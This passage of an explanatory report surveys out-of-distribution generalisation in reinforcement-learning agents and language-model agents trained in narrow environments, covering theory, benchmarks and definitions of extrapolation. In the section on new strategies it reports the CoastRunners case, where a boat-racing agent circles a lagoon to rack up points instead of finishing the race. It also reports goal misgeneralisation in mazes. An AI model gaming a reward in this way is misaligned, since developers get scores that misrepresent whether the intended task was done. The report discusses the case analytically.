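# Out-of-distribution generalisation in agents trained on narrow environments

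## Agents, environments and the question

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to perform well on cases drawn from a different distribution than its training cases. For example, an image classifier trained on daylight photographs might be tested on night-time ones. The problem is harder for agents because their actions affect the situations they face next, so one early mistake can lead to a situation quite unlike anything in their training.

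This report covers agents trained in narrow environments, meaning a single environment or a small family that varies in only a few respects. When such an agent encounters something different, it may fail, cope using habits it already has, or do something its training never contained. Researchers have looked for all three outcomes in mazes and video games, and more recently in language models that operate software.

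### An agent in a maze

A maze is about the simplest example that has all the parts of the problem. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a set called RandomMazes, in which a program generates square mazes with sides of 3 to 25 cells. The agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it and can move only to an empty adjacent cell. It earns a fixed reward for reaching the goal. An episode, meaning one run through one maze, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 500 steps. Suppose a researcher generates 300 of these mazes and trains an agent only in them.

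The environment is everything on the far side of the agent's decisions: what it observes, what its actions do, and what earns reward. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. In symbols, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of taking action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the observed situation $s_t$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the agent's neural network. Training looks for weights that make the expected total reward large:

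$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.82 at step 20 and about 0.13 at step 200, so shorter routes score higher.

Reinforcement learning is the search for such a policy by trial and error. At the start the weights are random and the agent wanders. Some episodes happen to end at the goal, and the learning algorithm then changes the weights so that the actions taken in those episodes become more probable. One algorithm, GRPO, is now common for language models, and Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, set out its central step. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ with total reward $R_i$ gets an "advantage":

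$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one of four attempts reaches the goal and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the actions in the success more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the attempts provide no learning signal.

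This procedure does not specify how the agent should reach the goal. It could recognise each of the 300 mazes from the walls near the start and replay a stored route. It could keep a wall on its right-hand side, which requires it to remember only its last move. Or it could build a map as it goes and head for the nearest unexplored opening. All three policies can collect plenty of reward in training, and the stored routes may well score best, since they contain no detours. But stored routes are useless in a new maze from the same program. The right-hand rule still finds the goal there, given enough steps, because it works in any maze without loops, and the program uses Kruskal's algorithm, which in its standard form produces only such mazes. In a maze with loops, the rule can send the agent round one block of walls for ever.

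The goal can be ambiguous in the same way as the route. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trains in mazes where the reward is always in the upper right corner, and then faces mazes where the reward may be anywhere. "Go to the reward" and "go to the upper right corner" produce the same behaviour during training, but can produce different behaviour when the reward is elsewhere.

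### Weights and context

So far the agent has improved only through training, which changes its weights. This kind of learning is slow, expensive and tied to the task. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard difficulty, which is that a change of task makes the acquired skills obsolete and typically requires training a new agent.

There is another way to improve, which leaves the weights alone. Give the maze agent a memory of what it has seen and done, and let the policy depend on that memory as well as on the current view. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$, where the context $C_t$ is the record of every earlier situation, action and reward:

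$$C_t = \big((s_0,a_0,r_0),\ldots,(s_{t-1},a_{t-1},r_{t-1})\big)$$

The context starts empty and grows by one entry at each step, while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. If the context spans two attempts, an agent that ran into a dead end on the first can avoid it on the second, which is called in-context adaptation. Clearing the context removes this adaptation but doesn't affect anything stored in the weights.

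An agent's ability to use its context comes from its weights, and so from training. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a common hypothesis that the trained network carries out some reinforcement-learning algorithm in its forward pass, the single computation that turns an input into an action. If so, training has produced a way of learning as well as a set of habits. Researchers who test an agent on an unfamiliar maze should therefore state whether they are measuring zero-shot performance, which means performance with no practice on the new task, or improvement over repeated attempts with frozen weights, since an agent might be good at one and poor at the other.

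### From language model to agent

A language model becomes an agent in three stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. There is no environment or reward in the sense defined above. The resulting model has learned a great deal about programming, shopping, law and mazes, but it has been trained to continue text rather than to complete tasks.

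The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect step-by-step records of tasks done well and train the model to reproduce them. The model still learns by prediction, but its errors in predicting the user's messages and the output of tools do not count. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system for generating simulated work environments, describes this adjustment. The messages and output stay in the record as context, and the model learns to produce only the agent's side of the exchange.

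The next stage is reinforcement learning, where the maze vocabulary applies almost unchanged. The state is text, such as the contents of a web page; the action is also text, such as a command or a click on a named button; and the policy is the language model. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Epoch AI, 2026). In the usage they describe, an environment is the set of actions open to the model plus whatever determines their effects, and a task is an instruction plus a grader that scores the outcome. For example, the environment can be a code repository with a bug, in which case the task is to fix the bug and the grader runs the tests. For less clear-cut work, suppliers write rubrics. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026) gives the example of a cloned PowerPoint in which a model repeatedly makes slide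 decks, which are graded against a rubric that consultants or designers may have written.

A single good example is enough for fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task with different scores, as the arithmetic above shows. The reward can therefore strengthen only what the model sometimes does. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least occasionally, say once in 64 or 128 attempts. This does not necessarily limit the model to what it could do before training, since strengthening one behaviour can make new attempts possible later.

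The researcher knows all 300 mazes used to train the maze agent and can check that maze 301 is not among them. It is harder to check whether a test is new to a language model, because nobody knows with the same confidence what its pretraining data contained.

### Three questions

Generalisation tests differ in how they depart from training. Maze 301, generated by the same program as the training mazes, is new to the agent but comes from the training distribution. A maze with sides of 40 cells lies outside the support of that distribution, the set of cases that can occur under it, because the program could never have generated it. A maze with locked doors changes what actions do. All three can be called tests of generalisation, but success on one is weak evidence about the others. Much of the disagreement about whether agents generalise comes from people having different tests in mind.

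**Does diversity yield new strategies?** A strategy is a pattern of action that serves a goal across many situations, such as exploring every branch before committing to one. Environment diversity can mean how many training environments there are or how much they differ. Five mazes with different features, such as loops, doors or moving walls, can vary more than ten thousand mazes generated by one program. "New" is also ambiguous, because an agent that learns by trial and error generates its own experience. During training, it can stumble on a strategy that was missing from everything its designers supplied.

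**Must a generally intelligent system produce its own heuristics?** A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as the right-hand rule for mazes, that usually gives a good action or estimate without a full solution. Heuristic generation means deriving a new one for an unfamiliar problem from knowledge of its structure, without long trial and error. An agent would be doing this if, in its first looped maze, it worked out why the right-hand rule may lead it in circles for ever and started marking the junctions it had passed, but not if it found the same trick after a million failed episodes.

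Writers on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum debated the question about heuristics in 2022 and 2023. The blogger nostalgebraist started the exchange in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022) by criticising the picture of an advanced agent as a fixed goal wrapped around general problem-solving machinery. Thane Ruthenis later treated the ability to generate heuristics as part of general intelligence in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023).

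These are also purchasing decisions for the laboratories that now train agents in purpose-built environments. Liu and colleagues write that developers usually train an agent on a narrow set of environments and then release it into a far broader range of uses. Barber and Denain heard prices of mostly $200 to $2,000 for a single task, and around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product as complex as Slack. They also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. One environment, built by the company Turing, is a fictional pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with salaries, internal emails and office disputes, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, a radio station's summary of an article in The Atlantic. Other developers generate environments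 automatically. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents a pipeline that produced 1,000 of them, on the grounds that a shortage of diverse and reliable environments limits agent training.

A laboratory in this position has to decide whether a good score on unseen tasks inside the Slack replica is evidence of how the agent will perform in a customer's office. It also has to choose between a hundred more tasks in that replica and one task in each of a hundred different programs. If training can produce an agent that derives heuristics for itself, the laboratory does not need to buy an environment for every occupation; otherwise, there is no obvious limit to the number it needs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes applying reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model on synthetic tasks, asks whether such tasks transfer to other tasks and to real-world environments.

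### Kinds of evidence

Theorems apply most broadly, since a proof about unseen environments covers every agent that satisfies its assumptions, including agents nobody has built. Whether real agents satisfy those assumptions is a separate question. Small experiments apply more narrowly but allow close control. A researcher who trains a small network on a handful of artificial tasks can vary the number of tasks while holding everything else fixed, and can verify that a test task was absent from training. This gives good evidence of cause and effect in the small network, but whether the result holds for a large one has to be shown separately.

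Generated game worlds sit in between. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a typical design. It trains separate agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from the same program, then tests each agent on levels held back from training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training and test scores. A small gap can mean that the agent learned a general rule, or that the test levels are too similar to the training levels to show whether it did. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) uses a variant that trains on data from 100 mazes and tests over 30 trials on 20 unseen ones. The first trial measures what the agent carries over from training, and the later trials measure what it learns in context. Very large game-training runs can show that training can produce a strategy nobody programmed or demonstrated, but they are too expensive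 to repeat many times under different conditions, so they are a poor guide to which factor was responsible.

For language-model agents, the distance between training and test matters most. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes harder or easier tasks within one environment from tasks in new environments, where the background knowledge, observations and available actions all change. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction and study the more demanding case, training agents in one of four environments (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory) and testing them in the other three. Even then, pretraining makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that does well in a laboratory simulator after training in a shop may be using knowledge from its pretraining text.

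Comparing a model's pass@$k$ before and after reinforcement learning can help show whether training added a new strategy or made the model more reliable at something it could already do. Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@100 of about 63 per cent. If training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@100 unchanged, the model has probably just become more reliable. A clear rise at large $k$ would suggest that it learned a new strategy, though no finite number of attempts can prove that the strategy was absent before.

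Scores do not show how an agent achieved them. Inspecting the network might reveal whether the maze agent has a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of actions, or only a set of wall-following habits. Because the network may not use a map it contains, the experimenter also has to alter the map and see whether the agent changes course. Tests on deliberately unfamiliar tasks come closest to measuring what people want to know about an agent in use, but a high score may still reflect an unnoticed similarity to the training tasks. Conceptual argument can show that a definition of general intelligence already includes heuristic generation, or that a claim about what diverse training "must" produce rests on an unstated premise, but it cannot establish what a given training run will produce.

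## What counts as generalising off-distribution

To measure how far a test lies from training, researchers need a label for every environment the agent might face. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supply one with the contextual decision process, a family of environments indexed by a context $c$. The context may be the random seed from which a program builds a maze, or a list of settings such as friction and gravity. It determines the environment, including where an episode starts, and it stays the same throughout the episode. (This $c$ has nothing to do with $C_t$, the agent's record of its own experience.)

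Training draws contexts from a distribution $p_{\text{train}}$ and testing draws them from $p_{\text{test}}$. If $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $c$, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}[J(\pi,c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}[J(\pi,c)]$$

Kirk and colleagues take $p_{\text{train}}$ to be the finite set of levels the agent trained on, for example 200 levels of a generated video game. Nearly every test level is then outside the support, even though the same program generated it. It is more useful to define $p_{\text{train}}$ as the distribution of levels the program generates, so that a new level counts as another draw from the same distribution, and to estimate the first term from the levels the agent trained on.

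An agent can also have a small gap between training and test performance because it plays badly everywhere. One that acts at random will usually have a gap of about zero. Suppose agent A wins 90 per cent of its training races and 70 per cent of its test races, while agent B wins 60 per cent and 55 per cent. B has the smaller gap, but A wins more often on unseen tracks. Kirk and colleagues see some reason to prefer an agent like B in a setting unlike both the training and test sets, because its score may be more predictable. But they recommend judging agents mainly by test performance on a specific kind of problem.

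### Four relations between test and training

The usual definition, given in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), is weak because it requires only that the training and test distributions differ. A test that uses the same tracks in different proportions meets it, and so does a test whose cases partly fall inside the training range. *Positional Attention* (2024), which tests networks on lists of numbers, calculates how large this overlap can be. In one "out-of-distribution" setting, up to 43.75 per cent of test lists could lie in the training domain, and in another, at most 0.34 per cent.

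Kirk and colleagues make finer distinctions. In their example, training either varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is a new draw from the same distribution. If training had left out friction values between 0.6 and 0.9, that test would be interpolation, because 0.7 lies between training values. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is a new combination of values that each appeared in training. Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training range. The last three cases are all strictly outside the support of the training distribution, so "outside the support" covers tests of very different difficulty.

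The survey gives two conflicting definitions of a new combination. The main text defines it as a context that is inside the convex hull of the training contexts but not among them. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training context. Here it is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so the survey's example of 0.5 and 0.5 lies outside it. The example does fit the definition in the caption to the survey's diagram, where each factor takes a value that occurred in training but the values never occurred together.

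Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "interpolation" in another sense. They took six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and made three versions of each: one with fixed default settings, one with each setting drawn from a range around its default, and one with each setting drawn from bands on either side of that range. Their "interpolation" means training and testing on the second version, which is a new draw in the terms above. Their "extrapolation" averages the results where the test version is more varied than the training version. For PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the success rate was 78 per cent when training and testing both used default settings, 71 per cent for interpolation and 48 per cent for extrapolation. For a simulated one-legged robot, the rates were 86, 40 and 10 per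 cent.

The direction of these results is more informative than their size, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the defaults would struggle in the middle version and fail in the extreme one. The extreme version also moves every setting out of its usual range at once, so the experiment doesn't test familiar values in new combinations.

In 2021, Kirk and colleagues also expected difficulty to depend on the kind of factor. They ranked values between familiar ones as easiest when the factor has a natural order, such as track length. New combinations involving an unordered factor, such as game mode, came next, followed by values beyond the familiar range of an ordered factor. Unseen values of an unordered factor were hardest. They saw no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to cope with entirely unseen values unless the agent had prior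 knowledge, suitable built-in assumptions or a way to adapt during use. Agents built on language models now have a lot of prior knowledge, so the ranking may not hold for them.

None of this works if levels are identified only by a random seed. Seed numbers are arbitrary, so level 301 is not meaningfully between levels 300 and 302, and the experimenter can vary only the number of training levels. The survey therefore recommends environments that combine random generation with settings the experimenter can control.

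### When nearly everything is extrapolation

Using the convex hull of the training data to define interpolation causes more serious problems in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the common definition, in which a test point is interpolation if it lies inside the hull and extrapolation otherwise. The paper argues that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

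A point is outside the hull if there is some direction in which it is more extreme than every training point. "Direction" here includes every weighted combination of the coordinates, and in a high-dimensional space there are so many of these that almost any new point is the most extreme in one of them. For $N$ training points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about what happens as $d$ grows:

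$$P(\text{new point in hull}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

At $d = 20$ the threshold is about 51 points. At $d = 100$ it is about 11 trillion.

Balestriero and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to keep new data inside the training set's convex hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. This holds even if the data lie on a one-dimensional curve that bends through that subspace, so the fact that real images fill only a small part of pixel space does not help by itself. Looking inside a trained network does not help much either. They picked random subsets of the 512 internal features that an image classifier computes. With 10 features, 90 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, lay in the hull of the training images. With 30 features,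 only 1 per cent did.

These are ordinary test images, and classifiers do well on them. If nearly all of them lie outside the hull, being outside it cannot be what makes a test hard. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test distributions are identical. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of the argument. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into a low-dimensional space and found that most test points fell inside the hull there. But he also concludes that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as significant but limited, which suggests measuring how far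 outside the hull a point lies.

For agents, the argument rules out defining "off-distribution" by the geometry of what the agent sees, because every new frame from a game would count as extrapolation, including frames from the training levels. The distinctions between contexts are less affected, because an experimenter usually controls only a few factors and can check the range of each. A new context can also be far more likely to fall within the training ranges than within the training hull. If 1,000 training tracks vary independently in 100 continuous factors, a new track from the same program has about an 82 per cent chance of being within the range seen on every factor, $(999/1001)^{100}$, but is almost certain to lie outside the hull. The weakness of this approach is that people choose the factors. A track of ordinary length and width may have a sequence of bends the agent has never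 met, and nobody will notice if the sequence of bends is not one of the chosen factors.

### A boat race, made stranger by degrees

Suppose an agent learns to race a boat. A program generates tracks that are either 1 to 2 or 4 to 5 kilometres long. Some races have fog and others have a strong current, but no race has both. The agent sees the water ahead, controls a rudder and a throttle, and earns reward for finishing quickly.

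| Test | What changes | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Another track from the program | Layout | New draw |
| A 3 km track | Length | Interpolation |
| Fog and a strong current | Only the pairing | New combination |
| A 10 km track | Length | Beyond the range of an ordered factor |
| Reversed rudder | What actions do | Unseen value of an unordered factor |
| A race in three dimensions | Observations, movement, probably controls | Largely outside the family |
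| Designing the fastest boat | Nearly everything except the aim | Outside the family |

Distance from the training distribution does not determine how hard a test is, because the same shift can affect two agents differently. On the 10-kilometre track, an agent that steers by the stretch of water in front of it does not need to know the total length and may do well, while one that has learned to use up its fuel by the fifth kilometre will stop halfway.

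With a reversed rudder, the agent cannot tell from the screen that anything has changed until it turns, so it can do well only if it notices the boat going the wrong way and adjusts. Kirk and colleagues still count this as zero-shot generalisation if the agent adjusts within a single episode. Replacing the rudder and throttle with a full set of ship's controls falls outside their definition, which assumes that the available actions stay the same. This assumption is less restrictive for a language-model agent, whose actions are always text.

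In three dimensions, perhaps with spaceships, a stored sequence of turns is useless, but some of the policy could still carry over, such as slowing before a sharp turn. In the design task, the agent chooses a hull and a propeller for a boat that someone else races. Enlarging the family to include design tasks and pooling all the actions would only record that design tasks had probability zero in training. It would not explain why learning to race should help with design. If it does help, the two tasks must share something the agent has learned, such as how drag increases with speed. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* states more generally that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution.

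### Chollet's grades, and what the developers knew

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, classifies systems, rather than tests, by how widely they generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every position shows no generalisation, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation, or robustness, is handling new cases from a known distribution after training on a dense sample of it. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. One of his examples is a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

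Winning on new tracks from the same program is local generalisation. Chollet classifies success on CoinRun, a platform game that tests agents on unseen levels, the same way. An agent that could handle fog, reversed rudders and unfamiliar vessels would be approaching broad generalisation in boat racing, and moving from racing to design would be closer to extreme generalisation.

Chollet also considers whether a task is new to the system's developers. They may have anticipated a task that the system has never encountered and prepared the system for it. If the boat's developers expected a race in three dimensions and programmed a routine for steering in depth, winning that race mostly reflects their foresight. Chollet therefore wants tests of broad ability to use tasks unknown to both the system and its developers. He attempted to create such a test with the benchmark he proposed in the same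 paper, an ancestor of ARC-AGI-3.

Under this standard, two agents with identical weights could earn different grades on the same test if only one agent's developers knew about the test in advance. That makes sense for judging the whole process that produced the agent, including the developers, but less sense for a customer who wants to know how the agent will behave.

### New situations, new strategies, new ways of learning

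So far "new" has described the situation, but an agent's strategy or way of learning can also be new, and any of the three can be new without the others. For example, when the boat agent finishes a 10-kilometre track by steering as it always has, it is using an old strategy in a new situation.

OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players despite crashing, catching fire and going the wrong way, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025). Google DeepMind (2020) uses the game to show how rewards given along the way can make circling the best policy.

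The agent was playing the game it had trained on, so nothing here was off-distribution. But its strategy was new to its developers, who had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The generalisation gap can also miss this failure. If every new track had a similar lagoon, the agent could score as well in testing as in training, giving a gap of zero, without ever finishing a race.

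A new way of learning would show up in how the agent improves. Suppose the controls never changed during training, and in its first race with a reversed rudder the agent stops, tries each control in turn and then sets off. It has found a new way to learn what its controls do. If training had included hundreds of control layouts, the same behaviour would more likely be a useful routine learned during training.

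### How to recognise a new strategy

Almost every long episode is unique in its details, so an unfamiliar sequence of actions is not enough to show a new strategy. A claim of novelty needs evidence that others can check, and four criteria seem reasonable.

- Someone can describe the strategy without reference to one track, for instance "cut the corner by riding the wave of the boat in front".
- The strategy is absent from the training rollouts (the recorded episodes the agent learned from) and from any demonstrations or text it trained on.
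- The agent uses it repeatedly where it pays and drops it where it does not, such as when there is no boat in front. This rules out lucky accidents.
- Earlier versions of the agent rarely or never produce it on the same test, even with many attempts. Otherwise the later training did not supply it.

The second criterion depends on the claim being made. Circling in the lagoon was new to the designers, but by the end of training the rollouts presumably contained a great deal of it. A strategy must be absent from all of training to support the claim that the agent invented it at test time, but only from the start of training to support the claim that training produced it.

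Researchers also can't easily establish from a sample that a strategy is absent from training. If they check 10,000 randomly chosen rollouts and find no wave-riding, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 0.03 per cent of all rollouts. In a training run of 100 million episodes, it could still occur in up to about 30,000, which might be plenty for the agent to learn from. A program that searches every rollout would be better, but someone has to define the strategy precisely enough for the program to find it.

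### The nearby-games objection

A sceptic could still object that the agent has done nothing new, since its policy for the unfamiliar game may be only a blend of its policies for similar ones. Chollet describes an extreme version, a lookup table that matches each situation to the most similar stored one and repeats the stored action. He argues that with unlimited practice data, such a table could "solve" any video game while barely generalising.

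Thane Ruthenis takes a similar view of language models in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. He suggests that the model has a ready-made routine with a slot for the variable's name, and that more impressive feats come from more abstract routines with more slots. If he is right, the model adapts only in ways its training has prepared it to. This is a conjecture about what happens inside the network, and he concedes that general intelligence is very hard to confirm or rule out from the outside.

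The objection becomes testable once "blend" has a definite meaning. Let $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ be the policies for the nearby games. A simple blend is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where the weights $w_i(s)$ are non-negative and add up to 1. A blend of this kind can never give an action a higher probability than the most favourable of the nearby policies gives it. If the agent regularly takes an action that all of them would almost never take in that situation, it is not blending them in this sense. Averaging the actions themselves is another option, but it often works badly. If one policy passes a rock on the left and another passes it on the right, their average hits the rock.

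The objection is harder to refute if the weights may depend on the situation in any way. The agent could then switch between familiar policies at exactly the right moments and produce a strategy that none of them contains. Calling that strategy "only a blend" would not explain how the agent chooses when to switch. To be worth testing, the hypothesis should specify the nearby games in advance and how the weights follow from similarity. It would also predict that performance falls steadily as the test moves away from those games. There is some evidence of this pattern in image classifiers. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports good results on test distributions that were mixtures of the training ones and failure after a large shift. Separate evidence is needed to show whether agents follow the same pattern.

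For large language models, it is hard to find training games similar to the test game, because most developers do not disclose their training data and outsiders cannot search it for a strategy. Some tests, such as the in-domain and cross-domain tests of language-model agents, separate the environments used in reinforcement learning from those held back. These tests control for what the model saw in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, but not for what it saw in pretraining.

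Researchers can write new tasks after a model's training has finished, which rules out stored answers to those exact tasks but not familiarity with the type. For example, a model given a boat-racing game written last week may have trained on decades of web advice about racing games. Tasks with invented rules that contradict the usual ones are a stronger test. If a model's training data is published, researchers can search it directly, though such models may differ from the most capable systems. If the data is undisclosed, outsiders can usually support only the narrower claim that a strategy is new relative to a particular stage of training or to an earlier version of the same model.

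## What theory proves about unseen environments

Suppose the boat agent has learned on which side to pass every type of buoy in its training races, and a new race contains two new types. The correct sides may be left and left, left and right, right and left, or right and right. If all four are equally likely, any pair of guesses is fully right in one case, half right in two and fully wrong in one. Every method of guessing therefore averages 50 per cent, including doing the opposite of what worked in training. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states the general result for problems with two labels, which is that every learner has an expected error of one half on unseen cases when averaged uniformly over all possible labellings.

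*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the no free lunch theorem by symmetry. For every arrangement of the unseen cases on which a learner does well, there is an inverse arrangement on which it does badly. The theorem rules out any guarantee of success that assumes nothing about how test cases relate to training cases. It does not predict that agents will fail, because nobody thinks the real world is a uniform draw from all possible worlds. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), how well a learner generalises depends on how closely its way of guessing aligns with the way the world is.

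One possible general-purpose assumption is that the world is simple. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a universal bias towards simplicity lets one algorithm succeed on all structured problems. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't always distinguish between goals that fit the training data. For example, when the reward was always in the upper right corner of the mazes, reaching the reward and reaching the corner were both simple goals that fitted.

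Generalising to new combinations of familiar conditions also requires an assumption. Suppose the best throttle setting is 80 per cent in clear, calm water, 60 per cent in fog and 70 per cent in a strong current. If the effects add, the best setting for fog and a strong current together is 50 per cent. But 30 per cent would fit the training races equally well, because none of them had both conditions at once.

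The theorems below make different assumptions to connect training to test. Those on acting under uncertainty assume that the true environment comes from a known prior distribution, and those on training over many tasks assume that test tasks come from the training distribution. The world-model theorems assume that an agent already performs well in many situations and show what it must have learned.

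### Not knowing which environment this is

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that agents can generalise poorly even when the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. They imagine a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5 per cent of them, peeking would have worked better.

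The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. If the agent sees the whole state and knows the process, some best policy needs neither memory nor randomness. A partially observed MDP, or POMDP, hides part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues show how finite training turns the first kind of problem into the second:

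1. Before training, there is a prior distribution $P(\mathcal{M})$ over the environments that might be the true one.
2. Training provides evidence $\mathcal{D}$, which rules out some of them and leaves a posterior distribution $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$. With a limited number of levels, many candidates remain.
3. A test episode is then equivalent to drawing one environment from the posterior and keeping it fixed until the episode ends, without telling the agent which one it is.
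4. The full state is now the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s_t)$, and the agent observes only $s_t$.

They call the result an epistemic POMDP, because the agent's ignorance hides the missing part. Nothing need be missing from the screen. If the true environment really does come from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this POMDP:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

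Consider an agent that must label a picture and may keep guessing until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. After training, it gives a new picture a 0.6 chance of being a shirt and a 0.4 chance of being a coat. If these probabilities are accurate, an agent that always answers "shirt" will never be right in 40 per cent of cases, so with a limit of 20 guesses it loses 8 points on average. An agent that switches to "coat" after "shirt" fails is always right by the second guess and loses 0.4 points on average. An agent without memory cannot switch, so its best option is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. It then answers "shirt" about 55 per cent of the time and loses about one point on average.

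Ghosh and colleagues ran this task with clothing photographs. DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to repeat the same label forever. Agents that switched to random guessing, or worked through the labels by elimination, had the same training score and did better on new photographs. Training did not favour either strategy over repetition, because an agent that knows every training label never needs a second guess.

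The best policy for an unfamiliar environment usually has to adapt during the episode, even if the best policy for each training environment does not. It may also take actions that are inferior in every candidate environment, much as peeking is worse than reading the map for a robot that can read it. Adding a fixed amount of randomness is not a reliable substitute for adapting, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. A good maze agent would act decisively in mazes like the ones it knows and explore in the others.

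There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Ghosh and colleagues trained four linked policies on overlapping samples of levels, penalising each for departing from a combined policy that gave weight to any action at least one of them favoured. With 200 training levels, the combined policy scored higher than PPO on new levels in three of four procedurally generated games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test score fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it had started from. The new method avoided this decline. However, four policies only crudely approximate a posterior over environments, and nobody can write down the true prior for a game or for a more complex setting such as an office.

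### Training over many tasks as Bayesian inference

In the labelling example, the agent already had its beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how training over many tasks can give a network such beliefs and teach it to update them. Their simplest case is prediction. Each training episode draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$, and the task generates a sequence $\tau$ of observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$. A network with memory has to predict each observation from the earlier ones without seeing $\theta$. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so its expected penalty over all tasks is

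$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log \pi(\tau), \qquad \text{where } P(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

This is smallest when the network's probabilities $\pi(\tau)$ equal $P(\tau)$. A network that reaches the minimum therefore makes the prediction

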